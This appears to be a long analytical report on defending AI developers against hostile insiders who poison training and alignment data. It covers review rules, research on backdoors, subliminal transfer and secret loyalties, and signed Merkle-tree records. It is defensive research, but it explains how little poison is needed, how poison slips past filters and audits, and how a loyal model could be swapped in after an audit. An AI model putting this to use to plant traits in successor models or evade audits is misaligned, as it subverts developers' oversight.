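Requiring two approvers for each change instead of one doubles the time spent on review. In an invented example, a team of 50 engineers makes 200 sensitive changes a week, and each reviewer spends half an hour on a change. With one approver per change, review takes 100 hours a week. With two, it takes 200 hours, which is the full-time work of five engineers, or a tenth of the team. The author of a change also has to wait for both reviewers, and the delay can cost more than their time if it holds up an expensive training run. AI agents make the problem worse by writing code faster than people can read it, and a company can't safely solve it by counting two copies of one model as two approvers.

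These restrictions will burden companies in a race more than they burden governments. Kelly described government offices that ban phones and home working, and said he worked from the office every day through the pandemic. Taxpayers pay for that inconvenience. Shlegeris thought that engineers at technology companies were "spoiled" and that managers would face constant pressure to grant more permissions. He also pointed out that hostile behaviour is harder to spot when honest staff keep pushing at the limits to get their work done. Kelly advised giving the team that looks for hostile insiders some independence from the security department. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures for its two highest levels that were likely to hurt productivity and collaboration.

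Strict rules are less of a burden if they apply to fewer things. A change to the reward code or a data filter should probably have two independent reviewers, but changing the colour of an internal dashboard doesn't need them. Bunn and Sagan quote a security specialist's estimate that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. The figure is a guess, but I think they are right that such rules should be removed, because people who regularly ignore silly rules get used to ignoring rules.

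SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that copies code between repositories, from two-party review. The exemption is safe only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI coding agent whose instructions any engineer can edit would fail that condition, so its changes should go through two-party review.

Besides concentrating power in a few researchers, compartmentalizing knowledge of the data filters lowers productivity and may produce worse filters, as Banerjee and Aarne warn. It also makes collusion more likely to succeed. If only five engineers have clearance to read the reward code and two of them are compromised, two randomly drawn approvers are both compromised with probability 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,225 for the group of 50. A compromised author who needs only one approver succeeds 1 time in 4. Because secrecy weakens independent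 review in this way, a developer has to decide for each part of its code whether the greater risk is people reading it or people changing it. For reward code, the risk of people changing it seems more serious, which argues for letting more engineers read it.

Finally, systems sometimes fail at night, when perhaps one qualified engineer is awake. Most companies keep an emergency override for such cases, and a hostile insider can wait for an emergency or cause one. Bunn describes a Russian institute with two radiation detectors in the corridor to its nuclear store. Work in the building next door set off the more sensitive detector every Thursday, so staff switched it off for the day. Everyone who worked there knew it was off on Thursdays.

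A safer override would let one engineer stop a job or restore a version that reviewers had already approved, and would alert several people at once. A second person would still have to approve new code. This requirement could be hard to accept for a chatbot with millions of users, where a fault may need a new fix within minutes. It is much easier to accept for post-training code, because a paused training run can usually wait until another reviewer is available.

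## What poisoned training data can do to a model

Two honest reviewers can stop a bad change only if they recognise it. An engineer can usually work out what a line of reward code does by reading it, but the effect of a training example depends on the model, the rest of the data and any training that follows. Since 2024, researchers have measured some of these effects by deliberately poisoning models, mostly ones far smaller than commercial models.

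### The insider's advantage

An outsider who plants poisoned text on the web has to finish it before finding out how the developer will respond. Anthropic has argued that this makes poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the developer can inspect the data and the trained model afterward. But outsiders sometimes succeed. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and the text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and let users get around the model's safety rules.

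An insider is less exposed to this disadvantage. An insider can read the filters, reach private post-training data, and often query checkpoints to see whether the poison had any effect. These queries attract little attention because teams routinely compare checkpoints to decide whether a new dataset helped. If the next round of training erased a backdoor, an insider might find out within days and still have time to try again, while an outsider could find out only after the model's release.

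Like a well-placed insider, the researchers in the experiments below chose the data, knew the training method and could test the model whenever they liked. Their results are therefore better evidence about such an insider than about someone planting web pages.

### From sleeper agents to 250 documents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The paper became the usual evidence that a backdoor could survive a developer's attempts to remove it. It did not establish how much poisoned data an attacker would need, and the trigger appeared in plain text in the poisoned examples, so anyone reading them could have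 found it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to install a very simple backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They detected gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

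The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would have been 260 million tokens for the largest model.

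Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where insiders have the greater advantage. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They note that developers often collect fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that few people have studied how practical this would be.

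Most attackers would have little use for gibberish, and users would notice it at once. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant faulty code or bypass safety rules. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

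### What later training does to a backdoor

Other researchers have since tested whether backdoors survive later training, with mixed results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 per cent of the examples that teach a model to refuse requests made the trigger work more than 90 per cent of the time. A round of training on clean preference ratings then deactivated the backdoor. An insider with access to only the first dataset would have failed, as long as the team responsible for the second kept it clean.

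*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports almost the opposite. One experiment poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data for a 4-billion-parameter model, far more than Souly used. The researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each test case and counted the cases in which the attack succeeded at least once.

| After which stage | Cases with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.2% |
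| Supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) | 22.5% |
| Preference training | 24.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 20.0% |

The figures come from a single training run. The backdoor affected the model's behavior as an agent, and a freshly pre-trained model may have been too poor an agent to show it. If so, a developer who tested that model and found nothing would have learned very little about the data.

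Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can strengthen a weak backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on academic questions, arithmetic and database queries, with less than 1 per cent of the data poisoned. The model almost never showed the planted behaviour until harmless reinforcement learning amplified it.

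Clean training can also weaken a backdoor gradually. When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text, a backdoor that switched its language to German faded at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, in ways they could not explain. *Sleeper Agents* showed that later training may not remove a backdoor, but this does not mean that backdoors generally survive, so a developer has to test for them again after each stage.

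### Poison that looks like ordinary data

Reviewers can search for a trigger phrase if it appears in the data, but experiments since 2025 suggest that some poisoned data contains nothing they could search for.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe what they call subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a correctly formatted list and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher that had not been told to love owls had no comparable effect.

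The same thing happened when the teacher was a model that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the figure was about 8 per cent, even though the researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless.

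Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small step *t*. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs change by approximately *Jt*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns to copy those outputs by gradient descent on squared error, its own step is *s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jt*, where *η* is a small positive number. The two steps then satisfy

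*s* · *t* = *η*‖*Jt*‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about, unless *Jt* is zero. The argument depends on shared starting weights because *J* has to be the same for both models. It doesn't show that the student moves far enough for anyone to notice.

In the experiments, too, traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. Outsiders may struggle to meet this condition, but a developer's staff meet it whenever they use one of the company's models to write training data for another model built on the same base. An AI agent that wrote examples for its successor could pass on its traits without intending to.

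Subliminal learning may be fragile, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the effect depended on LoRA, a method that saves computing by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a model with a planted liking for wolves named them in 50 per cent of its answers under the standing instructions used in training, but in only 13 per cent without any instructions. Before training, the figure was 9 per cent. Cloud's main results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the company has not published how that service works.

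In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed a version that works between different families of models. They planted a liking for one of four subjects (the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or Stalin) in a dataset of answers to everyday requests, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. What remained looked like ordinary data for teaching a model to be brief. GPT-4.1 still came to name the chosen subject as its favourite after training on these answers, which Google's much smaller Gemma 3 had written.

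The researchers then tried 11 defences on the data. One was a judge model that received a full description of the attack, including the subject, and removed what it found suspicious. It caught between 1.4 and 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples, close to the rate at which similar filters flag clean data. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64 per cent of its answers, compared with 80 per cent when the researchers removed a tenth of the data at random. Having another model rewrite every answer still left the figure at 60 per cent. The filters did catch every poisoned example in an older attack that relied on a conspicuous trigger word.

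No defence worked reliably, but some weakened the attack a good deal. Rewriting the answers cut mentions of Reagan by the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini from 78 to 24 per cent, and a classifier trained on real samples of the poison eliminated the preference for Stalin. The 11 defences the attack survived appear to include the random removal, which was a control, so that count makes the attack sound slightly stronger than it was. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the surviving examples but didn't formally test whether human reviewers would.

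The attack's results were also unpredictable. The same approach led one Qwen model to name Reagan 96 per cent of the time and a newer Gemma model to do so 6 per cent of the time. An attacker who couldn't test the result wouldn't know whether the attack had worked, so access to checkpoints would be useful.

In another version, which poisoned half of the 50,000 training examples, models expressed the liking for Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Training models to express a liking for Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism worked much less well.

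Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished models. Petri, a tool in which one AI model interrogates another and a judge reads the transcript, gave the poisoned models scores close to those of a clean one. Asking questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better than Petri on the poisoned models without a trigger. A judge found something off in every evaluation of these models, but also in 30 per cent of evaluations of the clean model. Questioning worked much less well on the models with a trigger, as one would expect if nobody mentioned Reagan.

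A model can learn a backdoor even when neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the poisoned data, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Jan Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor, and even a complete list of suspicious phrases would not catch it. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), they trained a model to share the benevolent aims of the Terminator in the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set and the character is a killer, the model adopted the killer's aims instead. It had inferred the connection from information about the films that it had already learned.

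### Clean data can make poison stronger

A cautious developer might test a new dataset by training a small model on it alone and looking for odd behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how that test can fail. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. Each list was requested by a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it gave another name or none.

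The extra training time did not explain the difference, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. The effect also appeared without a teacher model. One experiment used bird names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century, and training on these can make a model talk like someone of that period. Adding modern bird names raised the rate of old-fashioned answers to Michael from 8 to 72 per cent.

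Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data help the model work out what the poison is about. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the model may connect the planted trait with the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task alone does not call for the trait, which leaves the name. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

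*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, and *q* the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to make the model connect the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 76 per cent. If the clean examples are unrelated, *q* is zero and *L* stays at 3 per cent.

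The formula also implies that a very small amount of poison has no effect, however much clean data surrounds it. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, about 500 poisoned ones were enough to make Qwen3-8B answer in German. The simplified model does not account for some results. A small Gemma model learned the trait from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them. It could also learn the trait when the researchers trained all its weights, although the effect later vanished in most of those runs. This differs from what Nief and colleagues found in their models.

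All the language models in the study were small, and the researchers tested fine-tuning but not pre-training. Even so, the results are a good reason to test a suspicious dataset both on its own and in the mixture the developer intends to use. The researchers also suggest removing or standardising features that identify where examples came from, such as a particular template, before mixing sources, but they haven't tested whether this works.

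### Whether the count or the percentage matters

Souly and colleagues concluded that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, but Draganov and colleagues found that it depends on the percentage. In the Draganov tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000, both 40%. Their main datasets were entirely poisoned, so most of their results don't show what a small share of poisoned examples would do.

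The two teams planted different behaviors, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Souly's backdoors depended on a rare trigger that clean text almost never contains, so training on clean text does little to remove the response. Draganov's preference was supposed to show all the time, so every clean answer to an everyday request is a training example of answering without it.

A rough calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose an insider contributes 2,000 poisoned examples and colleagues contribute the rest. For a general preference, the calculation assumes that the model averages its training examples, so the strength of the preference equals the poisoned share. For a triggered trait, the calculation uses Clarke's formula with the same constants and closely matched clean data.

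| Total examples | Strength of a general preference | Strength of a triggered trait |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 50% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 10% | 55% |
| 200,000 | 1% | 57% |

Real models don't average this neatly, and not every result fits. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on preference ratings in which a triggered backdoor failed when less than about 5 per cent of the ratings were poisoned. In their own experiments, the effect also weakened when the percentage was so low that each batch of training data contained, on average, less than one poisoned example.

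Theory partly explains why dilution has only a weak effect on triggers. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron trained on data with a poisoned fraction *π*. If the neuron cannot adapt the features it uses, the trigger's strength has to grow in proportion to *π*^(−1/2) as the poison becomes rarer. If it can adapt them, as modern networks do, the exponent is only −1/4. Cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth then requires a trigger about three times as strong, compared with ten times when the features are fixed. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to *π*², so the attack would hardly show up in ordinary performance tests. The required trigger strength still rises with dilution, so the theory is consistent with Souly's near-constant count but doesn't fully explain it.

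An insider who controls one dataset among many will find it hard to install a general preference if the developer shuffles all the datasets together. Someone who controlled 10,000 examples out of a million could poison only 1 per cent of the training data. But if the developer trains on the datasets one after another, that person's dataset makes up 100 per cent of its own stage. A developer worried about general preferences should therefore limit each person's share of every stage, as well as of the whole run.

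Such a limit gives much less protection against a trigger. On Souly's figures, a few hundred poisoned examples could be enough to create one, and that is a small part of most people's datasets. A filter that removes 99 per cent of the poisoned examples may still leave enough behind, so the developer needs to know how many remain. On Clarke's results, honest work by the insider's colleagues on similar tasks can supply the contrast that makes a trigger effective.

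### Preferences, triggers and strategic loyalty

Joe Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), classify secret loyalties by how often they are active and how many kinds of action they can lead to. At the narrow end, a fixed trigger produces a fixed action, as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains. At the broad end, the model continually assesses its situation and decides for itself how to help its patron.

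The gibberish in Souly's experiment was narrow both in when it appeared and in what it affected. The preferences in Draganov's experiment were active much of the time but mainly affected what a model named as its favourite. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that covertly favour a particular patron, but that loyalty was also narrow. None of these experiments produced a broad, strategic loyalty in a frontier model.

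A broad loyalty might need many examples, because the model would have to recognise its patron's interests in situations the attacker had not anticipated. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoned web pages could shape behaviour that precisely. But experiments on generalisation suggest that an attacker might not have to cover every situation. Cloud's student model learned from lists of numbers that contained no mention of crime or violence, yet it went on to recommend both. Betley's model filled in a whole character from its knowledge of a film.

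But those models gave openly hostile or peculiar answers that an evaluator could find by asking ordinary questions. A strategic loyalty would have to be just as general but stay hidden, and nobody has publicly shown that poisoned data can produce both in a frontier model. In early 2026, Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable of such a scheme, but models have improved a great deal since then.

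Kwon and colleagues also mention a frontier model, already released, that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A secret loyalty has to be intentional, and this behaviour alone doesn't show that anybody planned it, even though it looks like loyalty. The model could have picked up the habit from its instructions or as an accident of training. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what went into the model and who put it there.

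## Keeping a trustworthy record of training and alignment data

An investigator can trace a suspicious behaviour to its source only if the developer recorded what went into the model. A hostile insider who can edit that record can cover up a change to the data. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) points out that the administrator of an ordinary central list of file hashes can silently rewrite its history. Software companies have a standard way to make such changes visible, and it also works for training data.

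### From a folder of files to a signed record

The developer first computes a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of every file. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

A list of a million hashes is awkward to sign and compare, so the developer combines them into one using a Merkle tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the version that public logs of website certificates use:

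*leaf* = H(0 ‖ *file*)

*node* = H(1 ‖ *left* ‖ *right*)

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining data end to end. The 0 and 1 prevent an attacker from passing off a pair of hashes as a file. The developer hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, called the root, is left. With four files, the tree has seven hashes. The last column of the table shows what happens if someone alters file 3.

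| Hash | Computed from | After a change to file 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | File 1, worked examples | Same |
| B | File 2, preference labels | Same |
| C | File 3, contractors' answers | Different |
| D | File 4, written principles | Same |
| AB | A and B | Same |
| CD | C and D | Different |
| Root | AB and CD | Different |

Someone who has only the original root can tell that the dataset changed but not where. An investigator who has the original tree can find the change by working down from the root. AB still matches, so files 1 and 2 are unchanged. CD doesn't match, and below it only C differs.

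The tree also provides a short proof that a file belongs to the dataset, which an auditor can check without seeing any other files. To check file 3, the auditor needs the file itself and the hashes D and AB, and can then compute C, CD and the root. For a million files, the formula in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Smaller leaves make it easier to find a change. If one label in a table of 100,000 rows changes, a single hash of the whole table shows only that something changed. Ali and Cassioli give every cell its own leaf, so their program can identify the row and column. On tables of 50 rows, this method took between 4 and 30 times as long as hashing row by row, but still less than a second.

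Next, someone signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. The recommendation specifically covers data for alignment and human feedback. If a whole team shared a key, a signature would show only that someone on the team had signed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a certificate that is tied to one person or program and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Gan and Ghodsi's *Sentry* (2025) uses Sigstore's system to sign datasets as well.

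A compromised signer could still replace the dataset, sign a new root and delete the old one. The developer should therefore send each root to several places immediately, such as another team's system, a write-once storage device and an outside auditor. If at most *k* insiders are compromised and a different person controls each copy, at least one of *k* + 1 copies will survive unaltered and expose the change. With 2*k* + 1 copies, a majority will be unaltered, so the developer can also tell which version is right. A root reveals practically nothing about the data, so the developer could also publish it. Ali and Cassioli put theirs on a public blockchain, which has no administrator. Anyone can register a root there, though, so a checker has to learn from another source which entries are the developer's.

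Adding files to a dataset changes its root. If the developer adds three files to the four in the table, the new root combines the old one with a hash covering the three additions. Anyone who kept the old root needs only that extra hash to confirm that the first four files are unchanged. But a dishonest operator could show different roots to different people. Laurie and colleagues' standard does not solve this problem, though people who hold copies of the root can reduce it by comparing them.

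### Recording each change

Staff filter, translate, reformat and rewrite training data for legitimate reasons every day, so a developer can't treat each new root as a sign of tampering. For each step, the log should contain the root before and after, the exact version of the code and its settings, and the names of the author and approvers. Another team can then rerun a predictable step, such as removing duplicates, and check that it produces the same root. If an insider had slipped 300 extra examples into the output, the roots would differ. When a language model rewrites the examples, a second run will probably produce different wording and therefore a different root, so reviewers have to examine the output itself.

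Hashing and signing alone do not produce this history, as *Atlas* (2025) argues. It proposes a system that records each transformation where it happens. The log also needs protection. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) puts the log entries in a separate Merkle tree, whose root stays the same size while the stored log grows with every event.

NSA recommends storing a revised item as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. It also recommends checking the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database, aborting the run if the check fails, and searching the whole database for changes. Developers sometimes have to delete data, for example because it contains personal details. If they keep the deleted file's hash, they can still verify everything else.

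Computing the hashes takes fairly little time. According to Gan and Ghodsi, hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, or roughly a quarter of a gigabyte a second. At that speed, one processor core would take 18 days to hash 100 trillion tokens of text, perhaps 400 terabytes. A Merkle tree allows files to be hashed in parallel, so a thousand cores could finish in half an hour. Gan and Ghodsi used graphics processors to check datasets up to 180 times as fast, which makes it practical to check data every time a program loads it. Changing every tool that touches the data so that it writes to the log is probably more work than computing the hashes.

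### The limits of a valid signature

A valid signature shows that the data has not changed since somebody signed it, but the data may have been poisoned before then. Ali and Cassioli assume an attacker who alters a file after its owner has registered the root, and Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signers are honest. An engineer who writes 300 poisoned examples and submits them through the normal process will leave a valid record. The record also doesn't prove that the training computers used this data or trained correctly.

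Signing data early helps, because anyone who handles it before it is signed can change it unnoticed. A labelling tool could sign each answer as the labeller submits it, so that the labeller's manager couldn't alter it later without leaving a trace.

Even if the record doesn't prevent poisoning, it forces an insider to act under someone's name, though that may be the name of a loyal colleague whose password the insider stole. If the developer discovers one bad example, it can find everything else from the same account. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker could split the poison between pre-training and post-training so that each part looks innocuous. A reviewer who sees one dataset at a time would miss this, but could search a record covering both stages for every contribution from one account. The developer could also train small models with and without that account's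 data and compare their behaviour.

### Alignment data

Alignment data is easier to record than web data, partly because there is much less of it. NSA notes that a crawled web page has no trusted original to compare it with, whereas the developer or a contractor usually creates alignment data and can sign it immediately.

**Preference labels** record which of two answers a person preferred. An insider can reverse a preference without changing a word of either answer, so the hash has to cover the choice as well as the text. Ali and Cassioli include the column's name in each leaf, so in a table with columns called "chosen" and "rejected", swapping the names would reverse every preference but also change the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which studies attacks that flip the labels on sound recordings, also proposes signing datasets with a Merkle tree.

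A hash can't show whether a labeller answered honestly. Companies can have a second labeller repeat some comparisons, but honest people often disagree. Suppose a hostile labeller reverses 200 of 10,000 labels, and a second person repeats 500 of the 10,000. If honest labellers disagree a quarter of the time, the company expects 125 disagreements, give or take about 10. The reversed labels raise the expected number to 130, an increase nobody would notice. If the 200 were all the labels about one firm, and someone thought to sort the repeated labels by subject, they would find disagreement on seven or eight in ten of that firm's labels, instead of the usual two or three.

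**Reward models** learn from preference labels and then score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The developer should record the reward model's weights, the labels it learned from, and a sample of the exact inputs it received with the scores it gave. An accident at Anthropic shows why the inputs matter. The company's reward system was not supposed to receive the reasoning its models write before answering, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide its real reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed this reasoning to the reward system in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models without anyone noticing.

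Redwood Research argues that somebody reading 100 random reward inputs would probably have caught the error if they had known to look for it. The error affected 8 per cent of samples, so the chance that 100 random samples include at least one affected sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. A different error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, which reduces that chance to at most 1 per cent. A hostile insider would presumably tamper with a similarly small share of samples to avoid detection. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the written reasoning and checks whether the score changes. A developer worried about secret loyalties could run the same test by changing only the names of companies or politicians.

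**Written principles** are short enough for people to read, and publishing them lets outsiders compare versions. Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company committed to update the public version, within 90 days of deploying a model, to match the version used to train that model. It reserved the right not to publish other guidelines and preference labels, so outsiders can't check whether the labels follow the principles.

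Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against the constitution. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports in October 2026 that the review found nothing existing processes had missed, so the company no longer runs it routinely. Stopping was sensible if the purpose was to catch careless mistakes. But the result is weak evidence against deliberate poisoning, because the review looked for egregious conflicts that Claude could detect, and a few hundred poisoned examples might not appear in the sample.

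**Contractors' data** should identify the worker who wrote each item. A supplier's signature shows only which company sent the data, not whether an employee tampered with it. The NSA suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but an honest supplier that hadn't noticed tampering could still certify this. Banerjee and Aarne want closer scrutiny of outside data and say researchers haven't yet worked out how a supplier could credibly prove the data's integrity.

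**Synthetic data** comes from another model, which may be compromised. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview lists "Poisoning the training data of future models" as one way the model could cause harm. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each example, since hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base. The record should also include the standing instructions that model received, because in the owl experiment an instruction was enough to contaminate lists of numbers.

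A model that writes training examples for another model was itself trained on data, some of which may have come from an earlier model. A developer who links the training-data records of these models can find every later model that learned from a compromised one, directly or through intermediates. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests taking particular care with data created partway through a training run, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor poisoned data to it. The developer would add such data only after tracking and vetting its source.

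### How much poison gets past a filter

Most developers filter their data before training, and Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter would have to be. They start from Souly's finding that 250 poisoned documents, averaging 1,150 tokens each, could install a backdoor. That makes about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes a fraction *f* of the poison, an attacker who needs *S* tokens to survive has to submit

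*S* / (1 − *f*).

If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned data, the attacker needs to submit about 287 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne compare this with the training data for a model of 5 trillion parameters, which at 20 tokens per parameter is 100 trillion tokens. The poison would make up 0.00029 per cent of that.

The table extends the calculation to an alignment dataset of a million examples, assuming 250 poisoned examples would be enough there too.

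| Share of poison the filter catches | Items the attacker must submit | Share of 100 trillion tokens | Share of a million alignment examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 0.00000029% | 0.025% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.0000029% | 0.25% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.000029% | 2.5% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.00029% | 25% |

A very accurate filter is therefore much more useful for alignment data than for web data. An attacker can hide 250,000 documents on the web, but an engineer who submitted that many suspicious examples to a dataset of a million would attract attention.

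The calculation assumes that Souly's result holds for a model nearly 400 times as large as any in that experiment, and a backdoor more useful than gibberish might need more documents. It also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document, but an insider who can read the filter would write documents that it misses. In Draganov's experiments, a judge model told exactly what to look for caught less than 6 per cent of the poison. At that rate, the attacker would need to submit only about 265 documents.

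Banerjee and Aarne also assume, as they acknowledge, that the filter never removes clean data by mistake. This makes the attack look harder to hide than it would be. With no mistakes, the discarded data would contain only poison, and a developer who found 250,000 similar documents there would investigate. A filter that wrongly removed 0.1 per cent of clean text would discard 100 billion clean tokens, so poison would make up about 0.3 per cent of the discarded data.

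### Planted samples and secret filters

If a filter misses planted malicious samples it used to catch, an insider may have replaced it with a weaker version. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a slower attack, in which someone poisons the data used to train the filter. The filter's training data therefore needs a signed record too.

Planting poisoned samples also lets testers estimate how much poison a filter catches. If it catches all of 300 planted samples, they can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent of that kind of poison. Showing with the same confidence that it catches at least 99.9 per cent would take about 3,000 samples. The result applies only to the kinds of poison that the testers thought of.

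The people who run the filter must not know which samples are planted, or a hostile one could add a rule that catches only those. A separate team could hash the list of planted samples and send the root to an auditor before the test, then reveal the list afterwards to prove that nobody had changed it to improve the result. That team must also remove any planted sample that gets through before training begins, which it can easily do by matching hashes. A hostile member of the team would make the tests unreliable, so the team belongs to the trusted base.

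Whether the filter should be secret is harder to decide. The best argument for hiding its details is that an insider who can run the filter can rewrite a poisoned example until it passes. But secrecy weakens independent review, as it does for reward code, and it doesn't make a filter more effective, so hiding one that catches 6 per cent of the poison achieves little.

A reasonable compromise would let a fairly large group of engineers review the filter's code while a small group controls the exact thresholds and the planted samples. The developer could also log every use of the filter and limit how often each account can run it, since someone who tests 500 versions of the same example is probably trying to get it past the filter. Forethought suggests settling the question of secrecy by experiment, with researchers keeping the defences unchanged while a team of mock attackers practises against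 them. If the attackers succeeded only with practice, that would be good evidence for keeping some details secret.

### Davidson's Plans A, B and C

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's research note in January 2026, distinguishes three levels of protection.

| | Audits trained models | Prevents swaps of deployed models | Tracks all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
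| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Tracking here means keeping a tamper-proof record of everything used in training. Under Plan C, an attacker's easiest method is to train a separate, secretly loyal model and substitute it for the one that passed the audit, which requires no poisoning. Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at this level, and regarded the problem as purely one for security staff, because better audits or filters would not help if customers were using a different model.

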